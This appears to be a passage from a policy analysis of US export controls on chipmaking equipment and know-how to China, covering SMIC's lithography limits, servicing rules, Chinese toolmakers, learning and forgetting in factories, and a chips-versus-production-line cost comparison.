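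### How far the older machines can go

Ahmad and Wagner describe a hypothetical N+4 process that SMIC could develop next without EUV. It could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, on a par with the TSMC 5 nm process that was already making Huawei's chips in 2020. SMIC would have to shorten the rows in which it lays out transistors, pack the transistors more tightly and probably use quadruple patterning on more wiring layers. Each change looks feasible, but together they would make this step harder than the last one and leave less room for error.

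A further step, N+5, could move power wiring to the back of the wafer and reach about 164 million transistors per square millimetre. That density would match one version of Intel's current 18A process, but at a much higher cost. After N+5, Ahmad and Wagner expect further shrinking to become increasingly unattractive.

The costs are already steep at 5 nm. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20%. If the first figure is the cost per wafer and TSMC's yield is 80% (an assumption), each working chip would cost SMIC nearly six times as much. The estimates come from a March 2025 trade-press report, published before SMIC had finished developing the process, and yields usually improve with production. They are therefore better evidence that SMIC has higher costs and lower yields than of how large the differences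 are.

A private chipmaker would not accept such a penalty, but a government that wants its own supply might. CNAS notes that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and that the extra electricity is less of a problem because China is adding new energy sources ten times as fast as the United States. Huawei's stacking method, LogicFolding, takes a similar approach by splitting a block of circuits between two or more pieces of silicon bonded face to face. This shortens the wires and fits more transistors in a given footprint. But SMIC still has to print every layer, so each stacked chip uses more of its lithography capacity.

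An immersion machine delivered to China today under relaxed export controls could therefore help make useful AI chips well into the 2030s, as long as China is willing to pay for the chips. The machine's value would fall sharply if China got EUV machines, because SMIC could then print the finest layers more cheaply. It would still be useful, though, because chips made with EUV use it only for the finest layers and older lithography for the rest.

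### Maintenance and the MATCH Act

These machines need spare parts and regular maintenance to last a long time. The American Enterprise Institute's figure of about six months between services comes from CNAS, so it isn't independent evidence. In *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, Tom's Hardware cites a December 2025 Financial Times report that Chinese fabs had used independent engineers to upgrade ASML machines with wafer stages, lenses and sensors from second-hand dealers. ASML is still allowed to maintain the machines but can upgrade them only within narrow limits. A fab that can replace a wafer stage without ASML can probably do much of the routine maintenance too, which makes CNAS's prediction of serious decline within a year without ASML's help doubtful. But some of the parts come from dismantled machines, and that supply is limited.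 Multi-patterning also needs better alignment than older chips do, so a neglected machine would probably lose the ability to make 7 nm chips long before it stopped working. ASML's survival rates don't show how long machines last without its service, because they come from machines that could get it.

The US Congress is considering whether to use this dependence. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch foreign ministry objects that each country should set its own export rules.

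In July congressional leaders moved to put the MATCH Act and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed the plan on 3 December. By then negotiators had softened the section on servicing. The earlier text would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the new text would let them do so with American permission, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Senator Ruben Gallego considers the bill too broad and has said that it may miss this year's deadline, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

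The softer version would suit a bargain with China better than a ban. Washington could permit servicing while the bargain lasted and refuse it once it ended, which would give it some leverage over machines it had already let China buy. But that leverage would depend on the Dutch government's cooperation or on American pressure to overrule it.

### Chinese-made machines

Foreign machines also lose strategic value when China can make its own. Chinese toolmakers supplied 35% of the equipment that the country's fabs bought in 2025, up from roughly 10% in 2022, according to figures from China's semiconductor industry association cited by Tom's Hardware. The share varies a lot by type of equipment.

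| Type of equipment | Chinese-made share of purchases in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | More than 40% |
| Measurement | 25% |
| Lithography | 18% |

Most of the lithography share consists of machines for older chips and for packaging. The overall figure also doesn't measure quality. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other Chinese chip companies called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". Even so, an imported etching machine now gives a Chinese fab less of an advantage over domestic alternatives than it did in 2022. Beijing has reinforced the trend by requiring that at least half the equipment for new fab capacity be domestic.

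Chinese immersion lithography machines have only just moved from the laboratory into production. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, has started making them, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that the company had delivered its first five. These machines are for testing on production lines, and reports put output at about 20 in 2027. Another maker, Yuliangsheng, expects to build 12 machines in 2026, according to the Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. The two companies' counts may overlap, because some reports say Aishengna absorbed Yuliangsheng's engineers.

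The new machines can reportedly print 28 nm chips in single exposures and 7 nm chips with multi-patterning. Neither maker has published figures for speed or alignment, which would show whether the machines can do this at a reasonable yield. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's design to an ASML model from 2008, while analysts at the bank UBS said Chinese lithography was about where ASML's was in 2004. SMIC and other fabs are testing the machines but still use ASML's for production.

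The Chinese machines also rely on foreign parts. Yuliangsheng's lenses come from the German company Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, but industry insiders told the Financial Times that such lenses are available second-hand in China. Many other components come from Japan. Chinese suppliers also have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion lithography needs, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). A fab with a Chinese machine could therefore still be vulnerable to a foreign ban on parts or chemicals.

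Even on optimistic assumptions, Chinese companies will take years to make as many immersion machines as China imported in one good year. If they made five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, then doubled output every year, they would have made 65 by the end of 2028. Their total would not pass the 90 or so that China bought from ASML in 2024 until sometime in 2029, and each machine would probably process fewer wafers than one of ASML's.

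A working Chinese EUV machine is further away. A prototype in Shenzhen has generated EUV light, but it had not exposed a wafer when Tom's Hardware reviewed the programme in August 2026. One Chinese team has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. Beijing wants chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

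Sources disagree on whether export controls speed up this work. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, argues that restrictions could push Chinese fabs to work with Chinese lithography makers, whose abilities could then grow much faster than expected. The Next Web adds that a fab won't accept losses from an unproven machine while it has a better alternative. CNAS argues that China has pursued self-sufficiency for over a decade and will continue whatever Washington does. In its view, a ban on sales and servicing would slow China down by forcing its few experienced lithography engineers to spend time keeping old machines running.

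ASML has an obvious interest in the outcome, but Lin's argument is plausible and fits the rapid growth of Chinese toolmakers since 2022. That growth also fits CNAS's account, since Beijing was subsidising the industry and setting quotas at the same time. If Lin is right, Chinese fabs would respond to a temporary easing of equipment controls by buying more from ASML and testing fewer domestic machines. When sales stopped again, China would have more foreign tools but a less capable toolmaking industry than it would otherwise have had. The rule on domestic equipment would limit that harm by guaranteeing Chinese toolmakers some customers.

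## Does chipmaking know-how ever wear out?

Chipmaking know-how can lose value as engineers retire, factories get worse at work they no longer do, and the industry moves on to processes that need different skills. But nobody can cut off a Chinese company's use of a recipe it has copied or a skill its engineers have learned, the way a toolmaker can refuse to service a machine after sales stop.

### Documents, people and organisations

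Know-how is easiest to copy when a company has written it down. A process recipe, for example, lists settings such as temperature, pressure, gas flow and time for each manufacturing step. A licence can oblige a buyer to stop using a recipe when a deal ends, but this has little effect where courts won't enforce it. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer whom it accused of stealing trade secrets. The engineer filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with Chinese government support, according to court documents cited in Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

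Recipes don't decay, but they are incomplete, because chipmaking also depends on tacit knowledge. Two machines of the same model can behave slightly differently, so a recipe that works in one fab may ruin wafers in another. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that a company loses some of what it has learned when it moves a new process out of the plant that developed it. Intel tried to limit such losses with a policy called Copy Exactly, under which each new fab reproduces the machines and settings of the first.

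Engineers use their own skill to fill some of the gaps in a chipmaking recipe. An experienced engineer may be able to tell from the pattern of dead chips on a wafer which machine has drifted out of adjustment. The company loses that skill if the engineer leaves, and a competitor can gain it by hiring them. A government can forbid some people to work for a foreign company, but it can't take back what they have already taught their colleagues.

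A fab also relies on routines that no single employee fully knows, such as who investigates a fault and how a lesson from the etching team reaches the lithography team. These routines can survive steady staff turnover because newcomers learn them from the people already there, but hiring alone doesn't create them. HSMC, a chip company in Wuhan, recruited a former head of research at TSMC as its chief executive and, Nikkei Asia reported in August 2020, more than 50 other people from TSMC. It ran out of money before it had a working production line. When it dismissed its staff in 2021, the engineers presumably kept their skills but had no fab in which to combine them.

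### The learning curve

Economists call improvement through practice learning by doing. They usually describe it with a learning curve:

c(n) = c(1) × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of units a factory has made so far, c(n) is the cost of the latest one, c(1) is the cost of the first, and b sets how fast costs fall. Each doubling of n multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, that factor is about 0.8, so each doubling cuts the unit cost by about 20%. The table applies this to a hypothetical fab that processes 100,000 wafers a year.

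| Years of steady production | Wafers processed so far | Cost of a working chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | $100 |
| 2 | 200,000 | $80 |
| 4 | 400,000 | $64 |
| 8 | 800,000 | $51 |

When a fab produces at a steady pace, each doubling of its cumulative output takes twice as long as the one before, so most of the savings come early. Help from an experienced foreign company is therefore worth most when a fab is starting a new process.

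In chipmaking, much of the saving comes from higher yields. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, note that as much as 90% of a new chip's output can be defective at first, and that this can later fall below 10%. At a constant cost per wafer, a fall from 90% to 10% would cut the cost of each working chip to a ninth. According to Hatch and Mowery, this improvement comes from deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs, not automatically from volume. A fab that processed many wafers without investigating its failures would therefore learn much less.

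### What chipmakers learn from each other

Irwin and Klenow wanted to know whether this learning stays inside a company. They used quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on 32 makers of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, covering seven generations of chip from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. On average, each doubling of experience cut costs by 20%. They measured a company's experience roughly as follows:

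experience = own output + a × everyone else's output

If a were 0, companies would learn nothing from their rivals, and if it were 1, they would learn as much from a rival's chip as from one of their own. The estimates averaged about 0.3, so a company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. But its rivals together made many more chips. If a company had made 10 million chips and the others 90 million, it would have the equivalent of 37 million chips' experience, nearly three-quarters of it from other companies.

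Irwin and Klenow found that companies learned about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, which suggests that China would pick up some foreign know-how even without export relief. They could not tell how the knowledge spread, but it might have been through joint ventures, conversations between engineers or people changing jobs. American controls now restrict some of those channels, so SMIC probably learns less from TSMC than Japanese memory makers learned from American ones.

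The learning rates are uncertain, partly because Irwin and Klenow had no data on companies' costs. They inferred costs from chip prices, market shares and an assumption about how demand responds to price. When they allowed costs to fall over time for reasons other than experience, the estimated learning rate for the 1-megabit generation dropped from 18% to about 1%. The average across all generations hardly changed, so it is more trustworthy than the estimate for any single generation.

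Experience with one generation of chip did little to reduce the cost of the next, with an effect large enough to matter in only two of the seven generations. When the industry moved to 64-kilobit chips, seven companies without experience of the previous generation entered the DRAM market, and five companies left. Since each generation lasted only three to five years, Irwin and Klenow concluded that the benefits of government support for chipmakers might not last long.

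Learning may carry over more between generations of other memory chips. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found that learning across generations was "pervasive" for EPROMs, which keep their data when the power is off. Irwin and Klenow's test could also miss general abilities, such as keeping a factory clean or training engineers, that help a company equally with every generation. More learning probably carries over at SMIC than in the DRAM data, because SMIC reached its latest 7 nm process through a series of versions that all use immersion lithography.

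### Do factories forget?

The learning curve assumes that experience lasts forever. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple tested that assumption on American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo design, during the Second World War. In their approach, a yard's experience shrinks by a fixed share each month and grows by the month's output:

K(t) = (1 − d) × K(t − 1) + q(t)

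*The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a Substack essay, describes research that estimated shipyards lost 15% to 25% of their accumulated experience each month, a very high rate. The researchers also found that yards that opened later started out more productive but did not seem to learn from other yards once they were building ships.

C. Lanier Benkard's 2000 study of Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner found that know-how faded more slowly. Each TriStar took more labour to build after production slowed in the 1970s, which an ordinary learning curve cannot explain. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience a month, or 39% a year, and linked the loss to layoffs and to workers moving into unfamiliar jobs.

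Later studies question both results. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), the economist Peter Thompson reexamined the shipyards using better data from the National Archives and allowed for changes in what the yards were building. The Substack essay, citing the physicist César Hidalgo, attributes to Thompson an estimated loss of 3% to 6% a month, but Thompson himself described the losses as much smaller than previously reported and possibly zero.

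*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes how Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski compared the costs of two aircraft, the TriStar and the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, before and after strikes. Costs rose slightly, then soon returned to normal. Much of what looks like forgetting could instead be the effect of parts and labour shortages, which also raise costs when production is disrupted. But managers kept the lines going during the strikes, so the comparison can't show what an organisation would forget if it closed for years.

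| Source of the estimate | Experience lost per month | Left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, shipyards | 15% to 25% | 14% to 3% |
| Benkard, aircraft | 4% | 61% |
| Thompson, shipyards, as the Substack essay reports it | 3% to 6% | 69% to 48% |
| Thompson's own summary | Possibly zero | Up to 100% |

None of these studies covers a modern chip fab. Chipmakers record far more data than wartime shipyards did, which should help them retain what they learn. But a small lapse that would hardly affect a cargo ship can destroy a wafer.

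Nuclear weapons provide better evidence about knowledge that nobody uses for decades. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for a 1995 study and concluded that design depends on tacit knowledge, the judgement that newcomers acquire by working beside experienced colleagues. If a whole generation stopped designing weapons, its successors would have to reinvent much of the skill, even if they had the documents. Britain and the Soviet Union both had detailed information from the wartime American project but still took years to build their own bombs. Tacit knowledge explains only part of that delay, because producing the plutonium also took years.

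An American attempt to resume making a warhead material code-named Fogbank is a clearer example of lost know-how. GAO reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew how had since left. Engineers eventually rebuilt the process but got poor results at first. They later discovered that the original material had depended on an impurity that modern cleaning removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded its role.

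### Why a running fab keeps its know-how

Forgetting seldom helps a government that stops equipment sales, because Chinese fabs can keep using the equipment they have. If an established fab processes 10,000 wafers a month and forgets at Benkard's rate of 4% a month, its experience levels off at 250,000 wafers. At that point, it forgets 10,000 wafers' worth each month and gains the same amount from production. The table shows what happens over the next year if each doubling of experience cuts costs by 20%.

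| What the fab does for a year | Experience at the end | Change in the cost of a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its output steady | 250,000 wafers | None |
| Halves its output | 202,000 wafers | Up 7% |
| Stops production | 153,000 wafers | Up 17% |

Even a year's closure would raise costs only modestly at this rate. At a loss of 25% a month, the upper end of the shipyard estimates, it would triple them. But SMIC has kept making 7 nm chips under American controls, so its engineers have stayed in practice.

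Washington could make Chinese companies lose their chipmaking know-how only by forcing their production lines to stop, for example by cutting off parts, chemicals or servicing. @lithos_graphein (2026), in the pseudonymous industry blog *Lithography War*, estimates that a servicing ban would put about 350 advanced lithography machines at risk. If those machines' output fell, fabs would lose some practice at making chips, but Chinese technicians would gain practice at repairing the machines.

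Withdrawing help works much better before a fab's staff have learned to run it alone. In October 2018 the United States barred Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese memory maker, from buying American technology without a licence. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, UMC, suspended the joint project. The new fab stopped work within months, before reaching volume production. SMIC, by contrast, had been running fabs for two decades when the 2022 controls took effect.

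### Engineers who moved to SMIC

SMIC built up its skills partly by recruiting from TSMC, and it kept those skills after two lawsuits. In the first, filed in 2003, TSMC alleged that SMIC had hired more than 100 of its employees and obtained trade secrets. SMIC paid $175 million to settle that case in 2005, then gave TSMC another $200 million and some of its shares in 2009 after losing the second.

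Liang Mong-song's career shows how much one engineer can take to a competitor. Liang spent about 17 years at TSMC and was among its leading researchers before leaving in 2009 and joining Samsung in 2011. Samsung then advanced quickly and began making 14 nm chips at about the same time as TSMC introduced its equivalent process. In 2015, after Liang had already helped Samsung for four years, Taiwan's Supreme Court barred Liang from working there until the end of that year.

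SMIC appointed Liang co-chief executive in October 2017 and began making 14 nm chips in volume two years later. In a December 2020 resignation letter, written during a boardroom dispute, Liang claimed to have taken SMIC from 28 nm to 7 nm in three years, work that would normally take a company more than ten. SMIC persuaded Liang to stay. In 2022, TechInsights took apart one of SMIC's first 7 nm chips and called the process a close copy of TSMC's.

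Liang had an obvious reason to stress the achievement in his letter, and he also credited a team of more than 2,000 engineers. SMIC could buy foreign immersion machines and get help from their makers throughout those years. Liang probably saved the company a lot of time because he knew which approaches had worked at TSMC and Samsung. But HSMC also had a celebrated TSMC veteran in charge. He had no established organisation to lead, and the company produced nothing comparable.

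Taiwan has tried to stop more know-how from leaving. In 2022 it made stealing "national core" technologies for a foreign power a specific crime, with sentences of up to 12 years. In July 2026 prosecutors brought the first such case linked to China, charging four former TSMC employees (Chen, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*, 2026). One is a former manager (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China*, 2026), whom prosecutors accuse of copying 21 confidential documents (James, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*, 2026). In August prosecutors also charged a former engineer at the memory maker Nanya with secretly filming company information to win a well-paid job in China (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data*,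 2026).

No court has yet established the facts in these cases. If the allegations are true, China is still trying to obtain know-how without American permission. Any later export relief would then add less to what China could get anyway, though a few documents could not replace a full programme of training and support.

### What the rule on US persons did

The licence requirement for US persons was introduced in October 2022. Within days, American toolmakers had withdrawn staff from the Chinese memory maker YMTC, and ASML had told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, all of whom had to consider whether their work needed a licence.

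The rule cut fabs off from hands-on help by engineers who could diagnose a fault on the spot and had seen the same fault in other countries. The shipyards and the learning curve suggest that such help is most valuable while a new line is starting up, so the rule probably did the most harm to processes that Chinese companies had not yet mastered.

The rule had much less effect on people who were not American. It did not stop a Taiwanese, Dutch or South Korean engineer living outside the United States from taking a job in China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department also exempted US persons working for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, leaving ordinary export rules and allied governments to control much of their work. Some people could escape the rule by changing citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese etching-machine maker AMEC, was listed as an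 American in the company's earlier annual reports and as a Chinese citizen in the one for 2024.

The rule also could not take away what Chinese firms had already learned. SMIC went on to develop a denser 7 nm process, and Chinese toolmakers more than tripled their share of the domestic market between 2022 and 2025. Both might have advanced faster without the rule, but nobody can observe by how much. If a government suspended the rule as part of a bargain and later restored it, it could send the engineers home, but the Chinese firms would keep what the engineers had taught them.

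### Former ASML staff and Chinese lithography

Former ASML employees contributed a great deal to the Chinese EUV prototype in Shenzhen. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the team included recently retired, Chinese-born engineers and scientists from the company, some of whom worked under false names. A national recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000 and help with buying a home. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, leads a group at a Shanghai institute that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

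Two anonymous people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Chinese authorities did not comment, but the account fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's findings on design skills. The project is also trying to spread those skills by having about 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while cameras film their desks. Graduates receive a bonus when they reassemble a part successfully. The films can't capture everything an engineer knows, but they preserve more than a manual would after the veterans retire.

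*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) considers what China could gain from obtaining one of ASML's EUV machines. It argues that taking the machine apart could speed up work on components but would not reveal how to make thousands of processes work together reliably, or replace ASML's relationships with its suppliers. The Commerce Department told ASML in June 2026 that it suspected China had obtained a machine. ASML denied it, and neither side had published evidence when the article appeared in July.

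Those suppliers hold a lot of the know-how. ASML has 5,100 of them, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). The Shenzhen team has struggled most with optics, which ASML buys from Zeiss, so hiring from ASML alone could not solve its hardest problem. ASML took about 18 years to go from its first working EUV prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. Low and colleagues use ASML's history to set a starting estimate for when China will make lithography machines on a commercial scale, which is the late 2030s for EUV machines and the mid-2030s for immersion machines.

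That forecast appeared a month before the news that the state-owned company Aishengna had begun making immersion machines. As Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, Aishengna gained experienced staff by absorbing teams from Yuliangsheng and another Chinese lithography company, SMEE. The news doesn't disprove the forecast, because Aishengna hasn't yet shown that its machines are good enough for mass production.

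### How a head start fades

Know-how can last indefinitely and still stop giving its owner much of an advantage. A fab that gets no foreign help also learns through practice, and residual advantage includes only what relief adds to that learning. Suppose foreign engineers give a new fab the equivalent of 100,000 wafers of experience, and it then processes 100,000 wafers a year, as it would have without them.

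| Years of production | Experience without help | Experience with help | Cost saving from the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 wafers | 200,000 wafers | 20% |
| 3 | 300,000 wafers | 400,000 wafers | 9% |
| 5 | 500,000 wafers | 600,000 wafers | 6% |
| 10 | 1 million wafers | 1.1 million wafers | 3% |

The fab that received help stays a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but that lead lowers its costs by less and less over time. Forgetting would close the gap sooner, because old lessons would fade and the fab would come to rely on recent production with or without the help. But if the decisive period in AI is only two or three years away, the early saving matters most.

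The gap would close much more slowly if the fab could not have learned the same things on its own. A working EUV process would give China abilities it might otherwise lack until the late 2030s, and no amount of practice with immersion machines would fully replace them. American negotiators should therefore worry more about help with a process SMIC cannot yet attempt than about help with one it has nearly mastered.

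Some lessons never wear out, even with very little practice. The most important may be that a method works. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that because commercial EUV exists, Chinese engineers "aren't starting from zero". They don't have to spend years finding out whether tin droplets can produce enough light. Documents and the results of failed experiments can also stay useful for as long as someone wants to make the same kind of chip. The skill of diagnosing faults and the routines that coordinate thousands of workers need regular use, which a fab provides by operating.

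Exact process settings and yield improvements mostly apply to only one node. If SMIC moved its finest wiring layers to EUV, it would no longer need much of what it had learned about multi-patterning them, but it would still need its skill in etching and deposition. A chipmaker's organisation can outlast any of these processes. Samsung entered DRAM in 1983 by licensing the design of a 64-kilobit chip from Micron. That chip was obsolete within a few years, but by the early 1990s Samsung was the largest DRAM maker in the world.

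## How do a purchase of chips and a purchase of tools compare over ten years?

Suppose a Chinese buyer has $12 billion to spend while export controls are relaxed. It could buy finished accelerators, which would be running within months but would then fall behind newer chips. It could instead buy a complete production line, which would make nothing for about two years but could then produce accelerators for a decade or more. On plausible figures, the line overtakes the purchased chips in under three years if the buyer can get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the accelerators it makes. China is short of HBM, and without enough of it the line might never catch up.

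### What $12 billion buys

Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 for each H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025). At that price, $12 billion buys 444,000 chips, each equivalent to one H100. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock at the time, so it could have filled the order without making more. The comparison assumes all the chips are running within a year and each is retired after six years, the period over which several large cloud companies write off their hardware.

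SMIC's SN1 plant in Shanghai is the best Chinese guide to the cost of the production line. Wccftech's *SMIC To Set Up $12 Billion Plant In Shanghai, China* gives its planned capacity as 35,000 wafers a month on processes below 14 nm, and Notebookcheck's *New US$12 billion factory for SMIC 7nm and other sub-14nm wafers* connects the plant to SMIC's 7 nm plans. The $12 billion works out to $28,600 per wafer of yearly capacity. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* has a similar figure for 5 nm, about $16 billion for 50,000 wafers a month, or $26,700 per wafer of yearly capacity.

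CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, estimated only $14,267 for a 7 nm line. *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (Jones, 2020), by a consultant who sells rival cost models, objects that CSET's capital figures diverge from the consultant's own at newer nodes. One possible reason is that chipmakers' announced investments often differ from what they actually spend. SMIC's figure is also an announced investment, but it is the more cautious choice here because it gives the line a smaller capacity.

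The $12 billion covers the building and a balanced set of machines, but not running costs such as blank wafers, chemicals, electricity, staff and maintenance. CSET's estimated price for a 7 nm wafer includes $7,016 for everything except capital. At that rate, running the line at full capacity would cost about $2.9 billion a year, or somewhat less without the profit margin in CSET's figure.

Yicai Global's *SMIC to Build USD2.4 Billion Chip Plant With Shenzhen's Gov't* describes two SMIC projects for 28 nm chips, one due to be ready in about a year and the other in about four. The comparison assumes that construction takes two years and that the first wafers take another five months to become finished accelerators, a lag that Epoch AI uses in its model of Huawei's production. The first accelerators therefore arrive after 29 months. The comparison also assumes that the line runs at half capacity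 for its first year.

### From wafers to accelerators

An accelerator often contains more than one piece of processing silicon, called a die. A line's yearly output is

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per accelerator

Huawei's current flagship accelerator, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A wafer has room for about 140 of these dies after allowing for waste at its round edge. At a 20% yield, 28 work, which is enough for 14 accelerators. Epoch AI rates the 950 at roughly half an H100, so each wafer provides seven H100-equivalents. The full line processes 420,000 wafers a year and would produce 2.9 million H100-equivalents at that yield, or 8.8 million at a 60% yield.

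The table shows how much working computing power the buyer would have after each period. It assumes that the line's accelerators also last six years and that the supply of memory is unlimited.

| Years after purchase | H200s | Line at 20% yield (H100-equivalents) | Line at 60% yield (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 444,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 444,000 | 860,000 | 2.6 million |
| 5 | 444,000 | 6.1 million | 18 million |
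| 10 | 0 | 18 million | 53 million |

The method agrees with a CSIS estimate for Huawei's previous accelerator, the 910C. According to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, CSIS calculated that 50,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield would provide 400,000 of these accelerators monthly. That result requires about 80 dies per wafer, which is how many fit at the 910C's die size of 665 square millimetres.

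The two yields are a reasonable range for the 950. If defects are scattered evenly over a wafer, the share of dies that escape them is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor, assuming that 70% of these chips work. The same defect density implies a yield of 35% for the 950's dies and 18% for the 910C's. Huawei's move to smaller dies would therefore more than double the computing power it gets from each wafer, although the 950's newer manufacturing process may have more defects.

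Huawei plans to double the performance of its accelerators with each of the next two generations, but the production line's total computing output would grow much less. Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from putting more silicon in each accelerator, which uses more of the wafer. SMIC's next process would fit only about 20% more transistors into a given area.

These outputs are far too high to treat as a forecast. At a 20% yield, one $12 billion line would make 5.9 million accelerators a year, the same number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, though they would be much weaker. The silicon looks so cheap because an H200's price also covers memory, packaging, design and Nvidia's large profit margin. The owner of a Chinese line would not pay Nvidia's margin but would still have to obtain the memory.

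### The immersion machines bought in 2024

The American Enterprise Institute faces the same problem when it estimates what China's recent lithography purchases could produce. It starts with the roughly 90 immersion machines that Chinese companies bought in 2024. A machine that exposes 275 wafers an hour for all 8,760 hours of a year makes 2.4 million passes, so 90 machines would make about 217 million. The institute concludes that the machines could support "several million" 7 nm wafers, presumably each year.

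With multi-patterning, a 7 nm wafer needs 92 to 116 passes, counting 80 lithography steps and one to three extra exposures for each of 12 critical layers. If the 90 immersion machines made every pass, they could process 1.9 million to 2.4 million wafers a year. Older lithography machines can usually print the simpler layers, which could raise the total to several million.

Either figure is the maximum for one step of production. No machine runs all year at its rated speed, because operators have to service it, change the patterns and run test wafers. Many of the 90 machines also went to companies that make memory or older chips. A fab also needs enough etching, deposition and inspection machines to keep up. The $12 billion line would need 32 to 41 immersion machines running at half their theoretical speed. At the average price implied by the institute's figures, they would cost $2 billion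 to $3 billion, so most of the $12 billion would go on other things.

China's actual output is much lower. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that the whole country was making fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month in February 2026. That is fewer than 240,000 a year, about an eighth of the lowest ceiling for the machines bought in 2024 alone. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher estimate for SMIC, of 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. That estimate is of capacity, which can exceed output, but this may not explain the whole gap.

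The institute's main point still holds after these corrections. Even with dies as large as the 910C's and a 20% yield, Huawei could get the 1.6 million dies it wants in 2026 from 100,000 wafers. China's immersion machines could process many times that number.

### Memory is the tighter limit

Epoch AI's study of AI chip components identifies advanced silicon, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the three main bottlenecks in making accelerators worldwide. Memory is the tightest of the three in China. If the $12 billion line ran at a 20% yield, its accelerators would need about 24 million stacks of HBM a year, with four stacks in each. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about two million stacks in 2026.

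China can already make more processor dies than it can match with domestic high-bandwidth memory (HBM). At a 20% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would provide dies for 1.7 million H100-equivalents a year. Chinese-made HBM can support only 240,000 Huawei accelerators in 2026, or 120,000 H100-equivalents. While that shortage lasted, an extra line for making dies would add almost nothing to China's computing power, so its residual advantage would be close to zero however long the machines worked.

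Beijing seems to see the problem the same way. Patel and colleagues report that during trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax controls on HBM but not on lithography machines. They calculate that if Huawei had enough memory for all the silicon available to it, its 2026 output could rise from about 300,000 910Cs to more than five million.

They predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026, but Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million. The main reason for the difference is the version of the 950 with slower memory, which transfers data at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the version with HBM. The slower version is better suited to processing a prompt than to generating an answer.

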